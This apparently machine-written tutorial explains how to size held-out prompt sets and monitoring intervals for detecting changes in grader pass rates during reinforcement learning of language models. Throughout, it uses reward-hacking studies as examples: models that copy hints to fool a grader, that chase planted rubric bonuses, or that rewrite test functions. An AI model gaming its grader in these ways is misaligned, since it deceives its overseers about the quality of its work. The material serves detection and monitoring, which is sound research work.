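# Sizing held-out evaluation sets and monitoring windows for AI grader pass rates

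## What is measured: graders, pass rates and held-out sets

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, something scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For large language models, the score often comes from a grader, which is a program or a second model that marks each output as a pass or a fail. The pass rate is the share of outputs that pass. Teams watch it during training to see whether the model is improving and to look for signs of reward hacking, in which the model learns to exploit the grader's mistakes.

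A measured pass rate is an average over a limited number of prompts and attempts, so it moves even when the model has not changed. Teams can largely rely on standard statistics to work out how many prompts, attempts and training steps they need to tell a real change from this noise. AI training adds complications: the model attempts the same prompt many times, the prompts may resemble one another, the grader makes mistakes, and the team checks the pass rate again every few steps. The calculations mean little until the team has decided which pass rate it is measuring.

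### Training against a grader

OpenAI's guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, which covers a service the company is winding down, describes training as a cycle of sampling, grading and updating. The developer supplies prompts, such as mathematics questions or programming tasks. At each training step, the algorithm draws a batch of prompts and the model makes several attempts, called rollouts, at each one (K is the number of rollouts per prompt). The grader marks every rollout, and the update shifts the model toward those with better marks. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used 32 questions per step with 16 rollouts each, or 512 rollouts. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used 48 prompts with 16 rollouts each.

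DeepSeek's algorithm compares each rollout with the others at the same prompt by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and 12 of 16 rollouts pass. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing rollout gets a weight of +0.58 and each failing one gets −1.73. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to that step. A rollout that passes only because the grader made a mistake gets the same +0.58 as a correct one, so training can reinforce a trick that fools the grader.

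OpenAI's *Graders* lists several kinds of grader: exact text comparisons that return 0 or 1, short programs, and models that give a numerical score with a pass threshold. A reward model, a network trained to predict how good people would find an output, becomes a grader once its score is given a pass threshold. For mathematics, code and logic, DeepSeek-AI used rule-based checks instead of learned reward models because it had found the learned models open to reward hacking in large-scale training. It did use them for general requests.

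Converting a score to pass or fail discards information. With a threshold of 0.5, the pass rate stays the same even if outputs that scored 0.9 now score 0.6. The rate also depends on how the team samples from the model. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) constructs a true-or-false test on which lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, from 1 to 0 raises the average score from 67% to 75% without any change to the model. A pass rate is therefore defined only for a stated grader and threshold, a stated population of prompts and fixed sampling settings.

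### Four pass rates

A team can keep some prompts and a second grader out of training. Each grader has one pass rate on the training prompts and another on the held-out prompts, which gives four rates.

| Prompts | Grader | What a rise can mean | What a fall can mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Training | Better outputs, memorised prompts, an exploited grader, or an easier batch | Worse outputs, a harder batch, or removal of easy prompts |
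| Held-out | Training | Better outputs on new prompts, or an exploit that works on new prompts | Worse outputs on new prompts, perhaps from overfitting |
| Training | Held-out | Better outputs, memorised prompts, or errors that both graders make | Worse outputs on familiar prompts, perhaps from exploiting the training grader |
| Held-out | Held-out | Better outputs on new prompts, or errors that both graders make | Worse outputs on new prompts, or a change of style that the held-out grader marks down |

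The rate in the first row is the training-side rate. Measuring it requires no extra rollouts or grading, because training already produces and grades them. In a run reported in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), with 128 prompts and 8 rollouts per step, the rate rose from 7% at the first step to 41% at step 50 and levelled off between 50% and 54%. But the batch changes at every step, so OpenAI warns against comparing the average training reward directly between steps. The pool of prompts can change too. Khatri and colleagues permanently dropped any prompt once its pass rate reached 90%, since the model no longer learned much from easy prompts. If a pool has a pass rate of 65% and a fifth of its prompts pass 95% of the time, dropping that fifth lowers the pool's rate to 57.5%, even though the model is as good as before.

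The grader may also change. Some methods use one network both to answer and to grade. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) explains that the measured reward can then rise because the network grades the same answers more leniently than before.

Scoring held-out prompts with the training grader avoids much of this trouble. The held-out set is usually fixed. Khatri and colleagues set aside 1,000 prompts and took 16 rollouts of each every 100 steps, while *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) describes 1,000 problems with 8 responses each, checked every 20 steps. Comparing the held-out rate with the training-side rate can help detect overfitting, meaning improvement confined to the prompts the model has trained on. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the final model reached an average reward of 0.752 on training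 prompts while its reward on held-out prompts had fallen to 0.539, under the same kind of automatic check. A flat training-side rate is also poor evidence that the model has stopped changing, because held-out performance can keep improving. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), accuracy on the single training problem hit its ceiling before step 100, yet average test performance gained another 3.4% by step 1,540.

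Held-out prompts cannot protect a team from a bad grader, because a trick that fools the grader on training prompts may fool it just as well on new ones. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) reports a training grader's score of 0.940 on held-out cases while the exactly computed true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. A team needs a second grader to detect that kind of failure.

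The least compute-intensive way to use a held-out grader is to re-grade existing training rollouts. The training grader and the held-out grader then score the same outputs, so any gap between their pass rates comes from the graders. However, the model has trained on these prompts, so a high pass rate from both graders may partly reflect memorization.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, held out both prompts and graders. They trained a model on medical and science questions, using a single grading model that checked each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 training iterations, they took 300 test prompts per field and had both the training grader and a panel of three stronger models mark the same answers on the same criteria. When the training grader was weak, the scores it gave climbed steeply, while the panel's rose much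 less and then levelled off. Since both sets of scores covered the same prompts, answers and criteria, the widening gap could not come from harder questions or from overfitting to the training prompts.

Even this fourth rate is an imperfect measure of quality. Mahmoud and colleagues call their panel a stronger reference, not the truth, and they found that judges working without the criteria preferred the untrained model in cases where judges using the criteria preferred the trained one. A held-out grader that applies the same flawed standard as the training grader will miss whatever the standard leaves out. Its only advantage is that training has not pushed the model directly toward the held-out grader's particular mistakes.

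### The questions in the set and the questions behind it

Suppose a team draws 100 held-out prompts, takes one rollout of each, and 65 pass. If the team repeated the measurement, 61 or 70 might pass instead. The standard error is the standard deviation of the measured pass rate over many such repetitions. For n independently drawn prompts with one pass-or-fail mark each, Miller gives it as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the pass rate. Here that is √(0.65 × 0.35/100) = 0.048, or 4.8 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured rate, from about 56% to 74%. Four times as many prompts would halve the standard error.

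This definition doesn't specify what counts as a repetition. The team could run the same 100 prompts again or draw 100 new ones. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues), published in February 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3, gives separate names to the quantities these two approaches estimate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions, which here means the pass rate on these 100 prompts, averaged over infinitely many rollouts. Generalized accuracy is performance on all the potential questions similar to those in the set, which here means the pass rate on the population from which the prompts came.

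Two extreme cases show how the standard error can depend on whether the target is the pass rate on this fixed set of prompts or on the population they were drawn from. In the first, every prompt has a 65% chance of passing on any given attempt. All the uncertainty comes from randomness in the rollouts, and the standard error is 4.8 points for either target. In the second, 65 of the 100 prompts always pass and 35 always fail. Running the same set again gives 65% every time, so the standard error for the fixed set is zero. For the population it is still 4.8 points, because another draw of 100 prompts might contain 60 or 70 that the model can solve.

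Real sets lie in between. Miller gives the example of a model whose chance of passing is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts. A third of the variance then comes from which prompts the team drew and two thirds from the rollouts. With 100 prompts and one rollout each, the standard error is 5.0 points for the population and 4.1 points for the fixed set.

NIST's *New Report*, the institute's summary of AI 800-3, explains that the usual calculation, dividing the standard deviation of the results by √n, gives valid intervals for the larger population of questions but needlessly wide ones for the fixed set in a benchmark. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark's questions without differing significantly on the larger population.

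The right target depends on the decision. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a driving test with published questions as a case where only the fixed set matters. A team deciding whether to keep training a model for general use usually cares about prompts it has not yet seen, and so about the population. Yet the graph it watches usually comes from repeated checks on one fixed set. OpenAI calls the validation average more stable than the training average, and part of that stability comes from reusing the same prompts. Wang points out that a curve from a fixed set, however smooth, shows only the noise from sampling answers, not the noise from choosing questions.

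The omission may be small when a team compares closely related versions of one model. Wang compared two training runs that began from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) on 500 software-repair tasks, and found that the choice of questions contributed about a sixth as much to the standard error of the difference as the sampling of answers did. A team would have to check whether the same holds for its own prompts.

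When the grader is a model, the choice of grader is another source of uncertainty, since the team could have picked a different one. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 judgments and isolated the error that arises when a judge favours particular systems more than other judges do. Adding judges reduces this error, but adding questions does not. It mattered a great deal when judges scored answers one at a time and almost disappeared when they compared two answers side by side. Pass-or-fail graders generally score answers one at a time, so the standard errors above cover only uncertainty about the rate under the chosen grader.

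### Deciding whether a rate has changed

To look for a change, a team compares the pass rates of an earlier and a later checkpoint. A statistical test assumes that the underlying rate is the same for both, and signals a change when the measured difference is larger than chance would easily produce. The significance level, often 5% by convention, is the false-alarm rate the team accepts, meaning the probability of a signal when nothing has changed. A two-sided test divides that probability between rises and falls.

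Power is the probability that a test detects a real change of a given size. Calculating it requires specifying that size, because a large drop is easier to detect than a slight one. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest real change that the test will detect with a given power, sample size and significance level. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that detecting a smaller effect, lowering the false-alarm rate and increasing power each require more observations.

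The calculations from here on use one example, in which a pass rate falls from 65% to 60% and the team wants a two-sided test at the 5% level to detect the fall with 80% power. The same arithmetic can apply to any of the four rates, but the example assumes that the prompts and the grader are both held out and that the target is the population of prompts.

Suppose the team marks 100 prompts before the fall and 100 different prompts after it, with one rollout each. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is about 6.8 points, which is larger than for either rate alone because both are uncertain. The measured rates must differ by about 13 points for the change to be statistically significant. The test would detect a real fall from 65% to 60% only about 11% of the time, so the team would learn very little from a non-significant result. The minimum detectable effect at 80% power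 is roughly 19 points, a fall from 65% to 46%.

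## Choosing the size of change worth detecting

A test that can reliably detect only falls of 19 points or more is of little use to most teams. How many more prompts they need depends on the smallest change they want to detect, which each team has to choose for itself. A reasonable choice is the smallest change that would alter a decision. If a team would go back to an earlier checkpoint after a five-point fall but keep training after a two-point fall, it gains little from adding enough prompts to detect the two-point fall.

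How much a change matters also depends on the baseline, the pass rate before the change. A fall from 65% to 60% raises the number of failures per 100 outputs from 35 to 40, whereas a fall from 95% to 90% doubles it from 5 to 10. The fall from 95% is also easier to detect, because the variance of a single pass-or-fail mark, p(1 − p) for a pass rate p, shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1. With 300 prompts before the change and 300 different ones after it, the minimum detectable effect at 80% power is about 11 points from a baseline of 65% but only about 6 points from a baseline of 95%. So the target should name both rates, as in "65% to 60%", not just the difference in points.

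### Which way the rate will move

When a model learns to exploit a grader, that grader's pass rate usually goes up. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, built a small task in which the pass rate rose while the answers got worse. The model had to use a table of rules to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, but the grader checked only the last two of the answer's twelve digits. Every prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so a model that copied the hint would pass. Some of the examples used to prepare the model before reinforcement learning already copied the hint. Over 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, with 320 training responses in all, the share of test responses that the grader accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. These figures are averages over five repeats,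 and both changes occurred in every repeat.

A team testing for a fall in the training grader's pass rate would have found nothing wrong, however much data it collected from that grader. Moya and colleagues prove that if the grader is the only source of information about correctness, the training record has the same probability distribution whether all the accepted answers are right or some are wrong. The target should therefore be a change in a held-out grader's pass rate or in some other measure of correctness.

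Even a held-out score may not fall. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known flaws in a grader. The grader gave each answer an ordinary quality score, plus a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature: particular words, a blessing, praise of itself or a set format. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on instruction-following and medical prompts with one bonus at a time. The model learned to pursue the bonus in six of the eight runs.

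On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, the model scored 42.8% before training and 47.4% after training without a bonus. It scored only 44.4% after training with a bonus for particular words, and 43.2% with a bonus for blessings. Both bonus runs lost much of the improvement that ordinary training produced, yet a team comparing the final model with the original would have seen a small rise. A team worried about lost improvement has to look for a shortfall against a comparison run or against the progress it expected.

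### How large the changes have been

Mahmoud and colleagues used their panel of three judges to measure exploitation more directly. At each check, they took the criteria that the training grader had newly credited since the previous check and calculated the weighted share that all three judges rejected. With a weak training grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger one, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

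A check with 100 independent new credits would detect a rise from 39% to 65% about 97% of the time, but would detect the science rise only about 46% of the time. Both rises are in the share of newly credited criteria, not the pass rate, and that share can move much further than overall quality does. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical model on 1,000 HealthBench prompts. With the weak grader, its score peaked at 29.3% at step 200 and fell to 27.7% by step 450. A team that sized its test to detect the 26-point rise would have had far too little data to detect this 1.6-point drop.

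Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found both a steep and a shallow decline in scores from a judge stronger than the one used in training. They trained models on medical and science prompts and had both judges grade answers to held-out prompts every 20 steps. In the science run with an 8-billion-parameter model, scored on 368 prompts, the stronger judge's score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and had fallen 21.5 points by step 600. In the medical run, scored on 1,000 prompts, it peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600. The training judge's score kept rising, to 72%.

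The table shows estimates of how often a team with 300 prompts per check would have detected each change in full. The estimates assume that every score is a pass rate and that the two checks use different prompts, with one rollout per prompt. Scores that give partial credit usually vary less from prompt to prompt, and reusing the same prompts usually makes a comparison more precise, so the real chances of detection were probably somewhat higher.

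| Run | Change in score | Power with 300 prompts per check |
|---|---|---|
| Moya and colleagues, digit task | 30.5% to 2.2% | Over 99% |
| Yang and colleagues, science | 67.5% to 46.0% | Over 99% |
| Wang and colleagues, medical, bonus for self-praise | 47.4% without the bonus, 36.1% with it | 81% |
| Wang and colleagues, instruction following, bonus for particular words | 33.3% without the bonus, 27.3% with it | 36% |
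| Running example | 65% to 60% | 24% |
| Yang and colleagues, medical | 31.2% to 28.2% | 13% |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, medical, weak grader | 29.3% to 27.7% | 7% |

With 300 prompts, a team would catch a collapse but would usually miss the shallow medical declines. The chance of detecting the smallest change in the table is barely above the 5% false-alarm rate.

Training also varies from run to run. Nearly all the results from Yang and colleagues come from single runs, but they repeated one medical setting with a 4-billion-parameter model, and the two runs averaged 26.2% and 23.1% over the same range of steps. A team comparing two training methods with one run of each could easily mistake a difference of that size for an effect of the method. Using more prompts would measure each run more precisely but wouldn't reduce the variation between runs.

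Most of these runs used small open models. Moya and colleagues used one with half a billion parameters, and Yang and colleagues used models with up to 8 billion. Mahmoud and colleagues used the largest, repeating their medical experiment with the weak grader on models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. The share of wrong new credits again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so this kind of exploitation did not decrease with model size over that range. However, they did only one run per size, in one field and with one weak grader. For a much larger model, the table is better read as a range of possibilities than as a forecast.

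### Abrupt shifts and slow drifts

Two changes of the same size can need quite different monitoring if one takes 20 steps and the other takes 400. In the medical run where Wang and colleagues rewarded particular words, the share of high-scoring answers containing the shortcut rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. In the instruction-following run where they rewarded a set format, the share took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%. They suggest the format was harder for the model to produce. When they asked the model directly for each feature, it produced the format 66% of the time and the words every time.

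For an abrupt shift, frequent checks matter more than large ones. A team could detect a jump from 20% to 60% about 93% of the time with just 30 prompts per check. Checking 30 prompts every 10 steps uses the same number of prompts as checking 300 every 100 steps and would reveal the jump much sooner, though it would also create many more opportunities for false alarms. The slow rise from 20% to 30% is harder to detect. Even with 300 prompts per check, the power is only about 81% after the full 140 steps. Both calculations assume that the team knows which shortcut to count. Wang and colleagues knew because they had planted it. A team that does not know the shortcut must rely on the overall score, which may move much less.

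When a score drifts slowly, it also matters which earlier check each new one is compared with. The science score in Yang and colleagues' run fell by about 1.1 points between checks. A team with 300 prompts that compared each check only with the previous one would have had about a 6% chance of a signal each time. Comparing each check with a fixed earlier checkpoint lets the fall accumulate. If the decline was steady, it would have reached 11 points, enough for 80% power, around step 400, which was 200 steps after the model started getting worse.

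This suggests setting the target for a drift by multiplying the speed of the decline by the longest delay the team will accept. At the pace of the science run, a team that wanted to notice the decline within 100 steps would need to detect a fall of about 5.4 points. That is close to the running example's fall from 65% to 60%, which a team using 300 prompts would detect only about a quarter of the time.

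It is hard to know in advance when to look. In the six runs where Wang and colleagues saw exploitation, it began between steps 68 and 478. They identified the onset with a rule that combined the gap between the two scores with how common the shortcut had become. In the medical run, doubling the bonus for particular words from 0.5 to 1 brought the onset forward from step 91 to step 70, and cutting it to 0.3 delayed the onset to step 133.

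The onset of hacking can vary a lot even between repeats of the same training recipe. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 runs on programming problems, covering 33 recipes and models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. In most of the runs, the model could pass by writing its own version of the function that tested its code. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts were hacks. They ran the larger model ten times on each of eight recipes, and used the median onset in five runs to predict the median in the other five. The prediction was off by 23.5% on average and by 44.5% for the worst recipe. A higher rate of hacking before training did not reliably mean an earlier onset. A team that checked closely only around the step where hacking began in its last run could miss the onset in the next one.

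Raising an alarm at half of all rollouts is also very late. If a team can identify hacks directly, the baseline may be close to zero, where small changes are easier to detect. With 300 outputs per check, the team would have more than 80% power to detect a rise from 1% to 6%. Building a detector that recognises the hack is the difficult part, and Deng and colleagues had the advantage of knowing the loophole and having a full set of correct tests.

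### The cost of a miss and of a false alarm

With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, a team accepts a 20% chance of missing the target change but only a 5% chance of a false alarm. Those settings make sense when a false alarm is the worse mistake, but during training a miss is often worse, because a false alarm may take a few hours to investigate while a miss may waste days of computing or put a worse model into use.

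Some invented losses illustrate the trade-off. The 32-billion-parameter run by Mahmoud and colleagues used 32 GPUs for about four days, or roughly 3,070 GPU-hours. Suppose that missing a fall from 65% to 60% would waste half of such a run, that a false alarm would stop all 32 GPUs for six hours, and that there is a 10% chance the fall has happened. With 300 prompts per check and a 5% significance level, the expected loss per comparison is about 125 GPU-hours, of which about 116 come from misses and 9 from false alarms.

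Raising the significance level to 20% would increase the power from 24% to about 50% and reduce the expected loss to about 110 GPU-hours. Adding enough prompts to reach 80% power at the 5% level would reduce it to about 39 GPU-hours. The extra prompts are worth adding if generating and grading them takes less than about 85 GPU-hours. This conclusion could change if the fall did less damage or an investigation took more resources. A team can repeat the calculation with its own numbers. If no plausible numbers justify the prompts needed to detect a two-point fall, two points is too small a change to target.

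### Why the measured change is the wrong target

Calculating a test's power after the results are in, using the change the team measured, can be misleading. Suppose a team marks 300 prompts at each of two checks and gets pass rates of 65% and then 64%, which is not a significant difference. The test's power to detect a one-point fall is about 6%, which makes the test sound useless even though it had an 80% chance of detecting an 11-point fall.

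Power calculated this way adds no information to the test result, since both depend on the measured difference divided by its standard error. A result exactly at the 5% threshold gives a power of about 50%, and any non-significant result gives less. The confidence interval is more useful. Here it runs from a fall of 8.7 points to a rise of 6.7, so the data are hard to reconcile with an 11-point fall but compatible with a 5-point one.

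Using a significant result to plan the next test can make that test too small, because significant results can exaggerate the change. Suppose the pass rate has really fallen from 65% to 60%. With 300 prompts per check, the measured fall must be at least about 7.7 points to be significant, so any test that detects the fall exaggerates it. On average, these tests show a fall of about 10 points, twice the real one. A team that sized its next held-out set to detect a 10-point fall with 80% power would have only about a 29% chance of detecting the real 5-point fall.

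Measuring a decline from a peak can exaggerate it for a similar reason. The highest of many noisy scores was probably helped by luck, so we should expect some later fall even if the model has not changed. This hardly matters for the 21.5-point science decline that Yang and colleagues found, but it could explain part of their three-point medical decline and part of the 1.5-point decline in Mahmoud and colleagues' run. A team can still use earlier runs to estimate its baseline and learn how fast scores can fall, as long as it sets the target before looking at the results of the run it wants to test.

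## Sample size for two independent pass rates

Once a team has chosen the change it wants to detect, a standard formula gives the number of prompts it needs. The formula applies to the simplest design, in which the team draws 2n prompts independently from the same population, uses n at the earlier checkpoint and the other n at the later one, and grades one rollout per prompt.

### Deriving the formula

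Statisticians call a false alarm a Type I error and a miss a Type II error. The probability of a false alarm is the significance level, α, and the probability of a miss is β, so power is 1 − β. In the running example α is 5% and β is 20%.

Call the true pass rates p1 and p2. Because the two sets of prompts are independent, the variances of the two measured rates add, and the standard error of the difference is

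SE = √([p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)]/n)

Miller derives the sample size from the measured difference that sits exactly at the threshold for signalling a change. If nothing has changed, measured differences follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with 2.5% of them more than 1.96 standard errors (SE) from zero on each side. A two-sided test at the 5% level therefore signals a change when the measured difference is more than 1.96 SE from zero.

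If the rate really has fallen, the curve centres on the true fall, p1 − p2. The test has 80% power when 80% of this second curve lies beyond the threshold, which happens when its centre is 0.84 SE past the threshold. The true fall must then equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Substituting the expression for SE and solving for n gives

n per group = (z for significance + z for power)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

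The two z values, 1.96 and 0.84, depend on how often the team will tolerate each kind of error. The term in square brackets measures the noise in individual pass-or-fail marks, and the denominator is the square of the change the team wants to detect. For a fall from 65% to 60%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.2275 + 0.24)/0.0025, or 1,468 prompts at each checkpoint and 2,936 in total. The standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points, so the team would report a change whenever the measured rates differed by at least 3.5 points.

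Stricter error rates require more prompts. Raising the power to 90% changes the second z value to 1.28 and the number of prompts to 1,965 per checkpoint. Keeping 80% power but testing at the 1% level requires 2,184. Miller's formula is more general. It allows for several rollouts per prompt and for grading the same prompts twice, which usually lowers the number needed. It simplifies to the formula above when the prompts differ and each gets a single rollout.

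### How the number grows as the fall shrinks

| Fall from 65% | Later pass rate | Prompts per checkpoint | Prompts in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 63% | 9,038 | 18,076 |
| 5 points | 60% | 1,468 | 2,936 |
| 10 points | 55% | 373 | 746 |
| 20 points | 45% | 94 | 188 |

Halving the fall roughly quadruples the number of prompts, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. The variance term hardly matters here, since it ranges only from 0.46 to 0.475 across the rows. It matters more at high or low pass rates, where fewer prompts are needed. A fall from 95% to 90%, for example, takes only 432 per checkpoint. A team that doesn't know its baseline can plan for rates near 50%, where the variance is greatest and a five-point change needs the most prompts, about 1,570 per checkpoint.

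Detecting small differences requires very large evaluation sets. In *evalci*, a paper that introduces a software library for comparing language models, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed the published scores of nine models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Two models scored about 83% and differed by one percentage point, which was not statistically significant after Chandrahas corrected for the 36 possible comparisons among the nine models. According to the formula, detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 22,000 questions per model, even if it were the only comparison. Chandrahas had to treat the scores as independent because the results for each question were not public. Comparing the models question by question would have been more sensitive.

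Often the team already has a held-out set and wants to know what it can detect. Solving the formula for the difference gives the minimum detectable effect:

p1 − p2 = (z for significance + z for power) × √([p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)]/n)

The later rate, p2, appears on both sides of the equation, so the team can solve for it by repeated calculation. They can start by setting p2 equal to p1 on the right side, calculate the difference, use it to update p2, and repeat until the result stops changing noticeably.

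| Prompts per checkpoint | Minimum detectable fall from 65% | Power to detect 65% to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19.3 points, to 45.7% | 11% |
| 300 | 11.2 points, to 53.8% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 6.1 points, to 58.9% | 64% |
| 3,000 | 3.5 points, to 61.5% | 98% |

A set of 1,000 prompts sounds large, but it would miss the running example more than a third of the time.

### Why calculators disagree

Statistical software rarely returns exactly 1,468. Most of the disagreement comes from how a program estimates the variance when nothing has changed. In that case both checkpoints have the same pass rate, so it makes sense to pool their results and use the average rate, p̄, which is 62.5% in the example. The source code that the R Core Team publishes for R, a free statistics program, uses the pooled variance to set the threshold and the separate variances to calculate power:

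n per group = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2))]² / (p1 − p2)²

This gives 1,471. The pooled variance term is always larger than the separate one, but only by half the squared difference between the rates, or 0.00125 here. The manuals for two commercial statistics programs, Stata's *power twoproportions* and SAS's *The POWER Procedure*, also describe a pooled calculation for the standard chi-squared test.

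Some calculators add a continuity correction, which subtracts 1/n from the measured difference before comparing it with the threshold. This allows for the fact that the number of passes is a whole number, while the normal curve is smooth. The correction adds roughly 2/(p1 − p2) prompts per checkpoint, or 40 here. NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator* offers versions with and without the correction and describes the corrected one as the most conservative. A team should plan with the correction only if the team will also use it to test the results.

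A one-sided test detects a change in only one direction. Putting the whole 5% false-alarm rate on falls lowers the first z value from 1.96 to 1.64 and the requirement to 1,157 prompts, about 21% fewer, but the test can then never signal a rise. That may be acceptable for a held-out grader if the team would act only on a fall, but it is a poor choice for the training grader, whose pass rate usually rises when the model exploits it. The team also has to choose the direction before seeing the results. Otherwise it will tend to pick whichever direction the data moved, and its real false-alarm rate will be close to 10%.

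Other calculators ask for Cohen's h, a measure of the difference between two proportions named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen. Champely, in *Effect size calculation for proportions*, defines it as

h = 2 × arcsin(√p1) − 2 × arcsin(√p2)

with the angles in radians. The transformation is useful because the variance of a measured pass rate depends on the true rate, whereas the variance of 2 × arcsin(√p) is close to 1/n whatever the rate. The difference between two independent checkpoints therefore has a variance of about 2/n, and the formula becomes

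n per group = 2 × (z for significance + z for power)² / h²

For 65% and 60%, h is 0.103 and n is about 1,470. The table rounds every answer up to a whole prompt.

| Method | 65% to 60% | 95% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Separate variances | 1,468 | 432 |
| Pooled variance for the threshold | 1,471 | 435 |
| Pooled variance with continuity correction | 1,511 | 474 |
| Cohen's h | 1,471 | 424 |
| One-sided test, separate variances | 1,157 | 341 |

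Apart from the one-sided test, the methods' sample sizes differ by less than 3% for the running example. For the fall from 95%, they differ by about 12%, mostly because of the continuity correction. Published tables show similarly small differences from the formulas. For 60% against 70%, MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power* lists 358 per group, and the formula with separate variances gives 354.

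Using a one-sample calculator to compare two measured rates can cause much larger errors. The tools in R Documentation's *Power calculations for proportion tests (one sample)* and *Power calculation for two proportions (same sample sizes)* both take h as an input, but the one-sample tool compares a measured rate with a fixed number that has no uncertainty, so its formula lacks the factor of 2. It would return 736 prompts for the running example, and a team that compared two sets of 736 would have only about 51% power.

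The meaning of n also varies between tools. Dalgaard's *Power Calculations for Two-Sample Test for Proportions* defines it as the number of observations in each group, whereas n in Stata is the total for both groups. A team that enters 300 in Stata therefore gets a result for 150 prompts per checkpoint. Reproducing a published example first can catch such mistakes. In UVA StatLab's *2 Proportion tests*, a comparison of 30% with 25% using 300 people per group has a power of about 28%. Swapping passes and failures turns this into a comparison of 70% with 75%, and the power stays the same.

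A team that doesn't know what change to target can't settle it with the conventional labels for h, because they are unrelated to whether a fall would change the team's decision. R Documentation's *wp.prop* repeats Cohen's suggestion that 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. From a baseline of 65%, a "small" effect is a fall to about 55%. A sample planned to detect that fall needs only 393 prompts per checkpoint, which would give about 30% power to detect a fall to 60%.

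### Where the normal approximation fails

The calculations above treat the measured pass rate as normally distributed. By the central limit theorem, this approximation becomes accurate as the number of independent prompts grows, but it can be badly wrong with few prompts or a rate near 0% or 100%. If the true pass rate is 98%, a set of 100 prompts contains two failures on average and none at all about 13% of the time. The possible results cluster near 100% with a long tail below, so their distribution isn't symmetric like a normal curve.

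The standard error is also wrong in these cases, because the usual 95% interval (often called the Wald interval) estimates it from the measured rate. If all 100 prompts pass, p(1 − p) is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as though the team knew the rate exactly. If 97 pass, the interval extends above 100%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often each kind of interval contains the true pass rate. They drew 100 true pass rates at random between 0% and 100%, and for each one simulated 200 test sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer questions. They found similar shortfalls when they compared two models on independent sets of questions.

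The 92.5% is an average over every possible pass rate, and the problem occurs mainly near 0% and 100%. For 100 prompts, an exact calculation shows that the usual interval contains the true rate about 94% of the time when that rate is 65%, but only about 88% of the time when it is 95%. The problem therefore matters much less to a team whose pass rate stays near the middle than to one tracking a nearly perfect score or a rare failure.

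Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements for a single pass rate. The Wilson interval contains every possible true rate that the measured rate would not contradict, using the standard error that each possible rate would produce. With p for the measured rate and z = 1.96, it runs between

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

The formula pulls the centre of the interval towards 50%, and it keeps the interval from shrinking to nothing or going past 100%.

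The other replacement is Bayesian. It starts with all pass rates from 0% to 100% equally likely and updates on the results, which gives a beta distribution with parameters 1 + passes and 1 + failures. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of that distribution. A third method, the Clopper-Pearson (or exact) interval, uses binomial probabilities instead of a normal curve. It guarantees at least 95% coverage, but Bowyer and colleagues consider it wider than necessary.

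| Result | Usual interval | Wilson | Bayesian | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 of 100 pass | 56% to 74% | 55% to 74% | 55% to 74% | 55% to 74% |
| 19 of 20 pass | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% | 76% to 99% | 75% to 100% |
| 20 of 20 pass | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% | 84% to 100% | 83% to 100% |

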